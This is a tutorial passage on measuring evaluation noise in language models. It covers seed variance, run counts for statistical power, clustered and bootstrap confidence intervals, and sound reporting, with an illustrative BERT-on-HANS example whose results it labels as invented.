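
Let σ be the standard deviation of a score between runs, and n the number of runs of each model. If σ is the same for both models, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

SE = σ × √(2/n)

The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of 12 points in accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap cases. If both models in a comparison vary this much, the standard error of the difference between their mean accuracies is 17 points with one run of each model and 5.4 points with ten.

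To plan an experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and solves for n:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. The table applies the formula to the spreads that McCoy and colleagues measured:

| Non-entailed HANS examples | σ (points) | Runs per model to detect 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
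|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all subcases | 12 | 91 | 23 | 6 |
| Prepositional phrases ("The judge behind the manager saw…") | 18 | 204 | 51 | 13 |
| Subject-object swaps | 17 | 182 | 46 | 12 |
| Clause under a verb ("said that…") | 8 | 41 | 11 | 3 |
| Relative clause after the subject ("The secretary that admired the senator saw…") | 4 | 11 | 3 | 1 |

The smallest run counts are slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known. A researcher who has to estimate σ from a handful of runs needs one or two more. For example, detecting a 20-point difference on lexical overlap takes about seven runs with a t-test.

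The spread of scores can also differ between the two models. Scores on passives have a standard deviation of only 1 point across copies of BERT because every copy fails on them. If a change to the model helps some runs learn passives but not others, the new model's scores will vary far more, and the formula should use σ_A² + σ_B² instead of 2σ².

An estimate of σ from a few runs is very rough. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives a similar table for speech models, based on six seeds, and warns that its entries are accurate only to an order of magnitude. With six runs from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true variance stretches from 0.39 to 6.0 times the estimate, so a comparison planned with six runs could need anywhere from three to 34.

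The same paper's rule for readers who have only one run of each model is to disregard any difference smaller than 2.77σ (1.96 × √2 × σ). For non-entailed lexical overlap, that threshold is 33 points.

McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 copies, so anyone who uses their code and settings can use those copies as a baseline instead of training their own. With 100 baseline runs, detecting a 10-point difference takes 13 runs of the new model, instead of 23 runs of each model.

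Matching each run of the changed model with a baseline run can also reduce the number of runs needed. Pairing multiplies that number by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the paired runs' scores. Scores may well be correlated when paired runs start from the same pretrained model. Sharing a seed number is probably not enough to make scores correlated, because Jordan found that changing a single weight slightly has about the same effect as changing the seed.

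Testing many subcases takes more runs. If a change has no effect, testing all 30 subcases at the 5% level will still produce 1.5 "significant" results on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 30 tests, this doubles the number of runs needed, and with five, it increases it by about half. A researcher who names five subcases in advance therefore needs fewer runs than one who tests all 30.

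### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher adds a term to BERT's training objective that should help it keep track of which noun is the subject. The researcher predicts a gain on non-entailed lexical overlap and fine-tunes BERT ten times with the new term and ten times without it. The baseline figures below are the averages from the 100 copies, and the rest are invented:

| Non-entailed subcase | Ordinary BERT | With the new term | Difference |
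|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swaps | 19% | 51% | 32 points |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 66% | 25 |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 57% | 24 |
| Conjunctions | 45% | 64% | 19 |
| Passives | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Average | 28% | 48% | 20 |

Suppose the average scores of two versions differ by 20 points over ten runs of each, and each version has a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the difference is then 5.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from 9 to 31 points (20 ± 2.10 × 5.4), so the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds.

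Next, the researcher looks at the entailed lexical overlap examples, where accuracy has fallen from 96% to 94%. If a general shift towards "non-entailment" were the main cause of the 20-point gain, accuracy on these examples would have fallen much further, although such a shift could still account for a small part of the gain.

The next step is to check whether the new version has lost ordinary accuracy. Finding no significant difference on MNLI would be weak evidence that it hasn't, because a small experiment can easily miss a real loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a better method, an equivalence test with bounds fixed in advance. The researcher might decide beforehand that a loss of half a point would matter. Zhou and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.24 points for BERT on MNLI, which gives a standard error of 0.11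 for the difference between the two versions with ten runs of each. If the new version averages 0.1 points lower, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.3 to +0.1. The whole interval lies above −0.5, so the researcher can rule out a loss of half a point or more.

The same paper also includes a null test, which applies the full analysis to two samples from the same model. This is easy to do on HANS with the 100 public copies of BERT, by repeatedly drawing two groups of ten and comparing them as if they were different models. The analysis should find a difference about 5% of the time, and a higher rate would mean that its intervals are too narrow. The paper also uses positive controls, which are cases with a known effect. Min and colleagues' swapped sentence pairs could serve as one on HANS, because they reliably improve BERT and a sound analysis should detect that effect.

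### Would the result hold for other sentences?

The interval from 9 to 31 points accounts for variation from retraining BERT, but not from the choice of test sentences. It is enough if the claim is only about these five HANS subcases. For a claim about lexical overlap in English, the five templates are a sample of many possible ones, and they might be unusually favourable.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to measure this uncertainty when questions come in related groups, or clusters. Let d be the difference between the two models' scores on one example. Using these paired differences removes the part of the variation that comes from some examples being harder for both models. The clustered standard error of the average difference is then:

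SE = (1/N) × √[ sum over clusters of (sum within the cluster of (d − average d))² ]

The inner sum comes before the squaring, so differences that point the same way within a cluster add up and do not cancel. If all the answers in a cluster agree, the cluster counts as one observation. When k clusters are the same size, the formula needs only the average difference in each:

SE = (1/k) × √[ sum over clusters of (cluster average − overall average)² ]

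In the worked example, the five differences are 32, 25, 24, 19 and 0, and their average is 20. The squared deviations add up to 586, so the standard error is √586 / 5 ≈ 4.8 points. Treating the 5,000 examples as independent would give a standard error of at most 1.4 points. Miller found smaller corrections on ordinary benchmarks that contain groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the one that assumes independence. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger.

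Five clusters are too few for this formula to be reliable. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends correcting for small numbers of clusters and always reporting the number of clusters. The standard correction raises the standard error from 4.8 to 5.4 points, and the 95% interval then runs from 5 to 35 points. Even this interval is doubtful, since *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes 20 clusters as near the lower limit for such methods. Writing new templates is the better remedy.

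### Resampling runs and examples together

Both kinds of uncertainty belong in one interval when the claim is about a training method and a whole construction. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, provide a method for this, the Multi-Bootstrap. It starts from a table of results with a row for each run and a column for each test example:

1. Draw as many runs as there are in the table, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
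2. Draw test examples in the same way. For HANS, this means drawing whole templates.
3. Calculate the difference between the two models from the drawn runs and examples only.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval, and the share of results below zero is the p-value for the claim that the change helps.

The researcher always uses the same draw of examples for both models. If the runs come in pairs, both models also share the same draw of runs. Otherwise, the researcher draws runs separately for each model.

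Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times and tested the copies for gender bias on Winogender, a set of template sentences about occupations. They measured the correlation between a model's guesses about pronouns and the real share of women in each occupation. It ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, so a study of one copy could have found anything from weak to strong bias. Further training on sentences with swapped pronouns lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, and a paired Multi-Bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.001.

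They then asked whether pretraining from scratch on the swapped sentences would work even better. The average correlation was lower again, by 0.064, but the p-value depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A team that had accounted only for variation between seeds would have reported a clear success. For this measure, Sellam and colleagues also resampled the 60 occupations rather than the 720 sentences made from them. The equivalent for HANS is to resample whole templates.

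*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a single regression model can replace separate paired tests when more than two models are compared. The regression treats the questions and their clusters as random samples and limits the chance of any false positive across all the comparisons. The software library *evalci* (2026) runs paired and clustered comparisons on the output of common evaluation programs. Neither the regression nor the library removes the need to train the models more than once.

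### Reporting the two parts of the variance

Authors should report the single-example and covariance parts of the variance between runs alongside the mean, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. They can calculate both parts from the same table of each run's results on each example.

In the worked example, the single-example part of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points (√(0.25/5,000)). The observed standard deviation is 12 points, so nearly all of the variance is covariance between examples.

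Authors who publish the whole table of answers let readers calculate all of these quantities, including the clustered errors and the Multi-Bootstrap.

### Small second tests

Handwritten sentences make a good second test because they can vary more than templates do, but there are usually few of them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating an average as normally distributed when the sample is large. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap also did badly on small samples.

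The problem is worst when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, as it is on many HANS subcases. If a model gets all 20 sentences in a small test right, the usual formula √(p(1−p)/N) gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain to be 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 84% to 100% here, or a simple Bayesian calculation. The Bayesian calculation starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S right answers out of N, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For 20 out of 20, the middle 95% of that distribution is also about 84% to 100%.

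In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the only method that worked for clustered questions at every sample size was a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, drawn from a shared distribution. They agree with Miller that the normal approximation is adequate for large tests and disagree only about small ones. HANS has only 30 clusters when it is used to support a claim about syntax in general, so their warning about small tests applies to it too.

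A paired comparison also shows how many new sentences to write. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share q of the sentences, and the difference in accuracy is δ, the number of independent sentences needed is:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²) / δ²

With q = 30% and δ = 10 points, that is 228 sentences. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies an equivalent formula to public leaderboards. On one of them, 11 of 40 pairs of models were too close to separate with the number of questions it had. On another, MMLU-Pro, the test could not reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten, or six once Kotawala allowed for clustering by subject. Kotawala also warns against a common mistake, which is to take the sample size that several popular calculators give for each of two separate groups and multiply it by one minus the correlation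 between the models. This gives only half the number that a paired test needs.

### When there is only one training run

Few groups can afford to pretrain a large model ten times. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), repeated seeds are uncommon in comparisons of models of this kind, including ones with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The paper uses three seeds for nearly all of its pretraining comparisons, which go up to 3.1 billion parameters. Three seeds can be enough for a large effect. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained two versions of a half-billion-parameter model three times each, and on four measures the averages differed by 7 to 12 times the standard deviation between seeds.

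Repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute than repeating all of the training, and it can change the conclusion. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds. Scores varied more between these runs than they did after any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested.

When only one training run is available, its late checkpoints give some idea of the noise. Heineman and colleagues found that 20 checkpoints gave an adequate estimate of checkpoint noise, by a loose standard, for 34 of 39 benchmarks. Averaging over checkpoints can also make a comparison more precise. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With one checkpoint from each run, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, too small to be significant. Averaging each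 task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

That result is about those two runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run. The unit of replication is the training run, because if a run is lucky, all its checkpoints are too.

For prompted models, the researcher can write several wordings of the instructions in advance and use all of them with both models. The difference between the models under each wording then counts as one observation. Messing found that, in two applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that allowed for the wording of the prompt and the choice of AI judge. HANS doesn't require a judge, so only the choice of wording applies to it.

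Miller suggests two ways to reduce the noise from sampling. If the model answers with a single word, the evaluator can record the probability the model gives to the right answer instead of sampling one answer. If the model reasons before answering, the evaluator can ask each question several times and average the results. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times halves it. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the part of the variance that repeating the questions can't remove.

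None of these steps shows what would happen if the developer trained the model again. Sellam and colleagues separate claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it, and a single training run supports only claims about the trained model. An evaluator can report that one released model did better than another on non-entailed passives under eight prompts, but not that its developer's training method produces models that handle passives better.

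### Writing up the result

Suppose that the researcher in the worked example also tests the new version on 300 handwritten sentences, and that the other HANS groups have not changed. An unsound report of the result would be:

> Our syntax-aware BERT scores 63% on HANS, compared with 57% for BERT, which shows that it understands syntax better.

The 63% comes from the best of the ten runs, whose average is 60%, while the 57% is an average for ordinary BERT. The sentence also hides the failure on passives and turns a result on four sentence types into a claim about syntax. A sound report is longer:

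> The new training term raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap examples in HANS from 28% to 48%. The 95% interval for the gain is 9 to 31 points, which accounts for variation between fine-tuning runs. Each version was fine-tuned ten times, and no settings were chosen using HANS. Accuracy improved on four of the five subcases and stayed at 1% on the fifth, passives. Accuracy on entailed overlap examples fell from 96% to 94%, and accuracy on MNLI changed by −0.1 points (−0.3 to +0.1). On 300 new sentences, the gain was 12 points (2 to 22, resampling both runs and sentences).

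The smaller gain on the new sentences is probably a better guide to what the change would do elsewhere. Under Bowman's rule, the report of the failure on passives should also mention BERT's age.

Readers can look for a few signs that a paper has misused a diagnostic set:

| Sign | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| One run of each model | On non-entailed lexical overlap, chance alone can produce a gap of 30 points |
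| Only an overall average | The model may have switched its default answer |
| Settings or checkpoint chosen on the test | The score may overstate what the method usually achieves |
| Baseline copied from another paper | The gap may come from different code or a different stopping point |
| No second test | The model may have learned the templates |

Choosing between models by their scores on a small test is especially risky. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes picking checkpoints by their scores on 36 questions. On 500 questions, the best scores fell by 7 to 11 points. The version that had looked best was still the best of its family, but the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints had been smaller than the noise.
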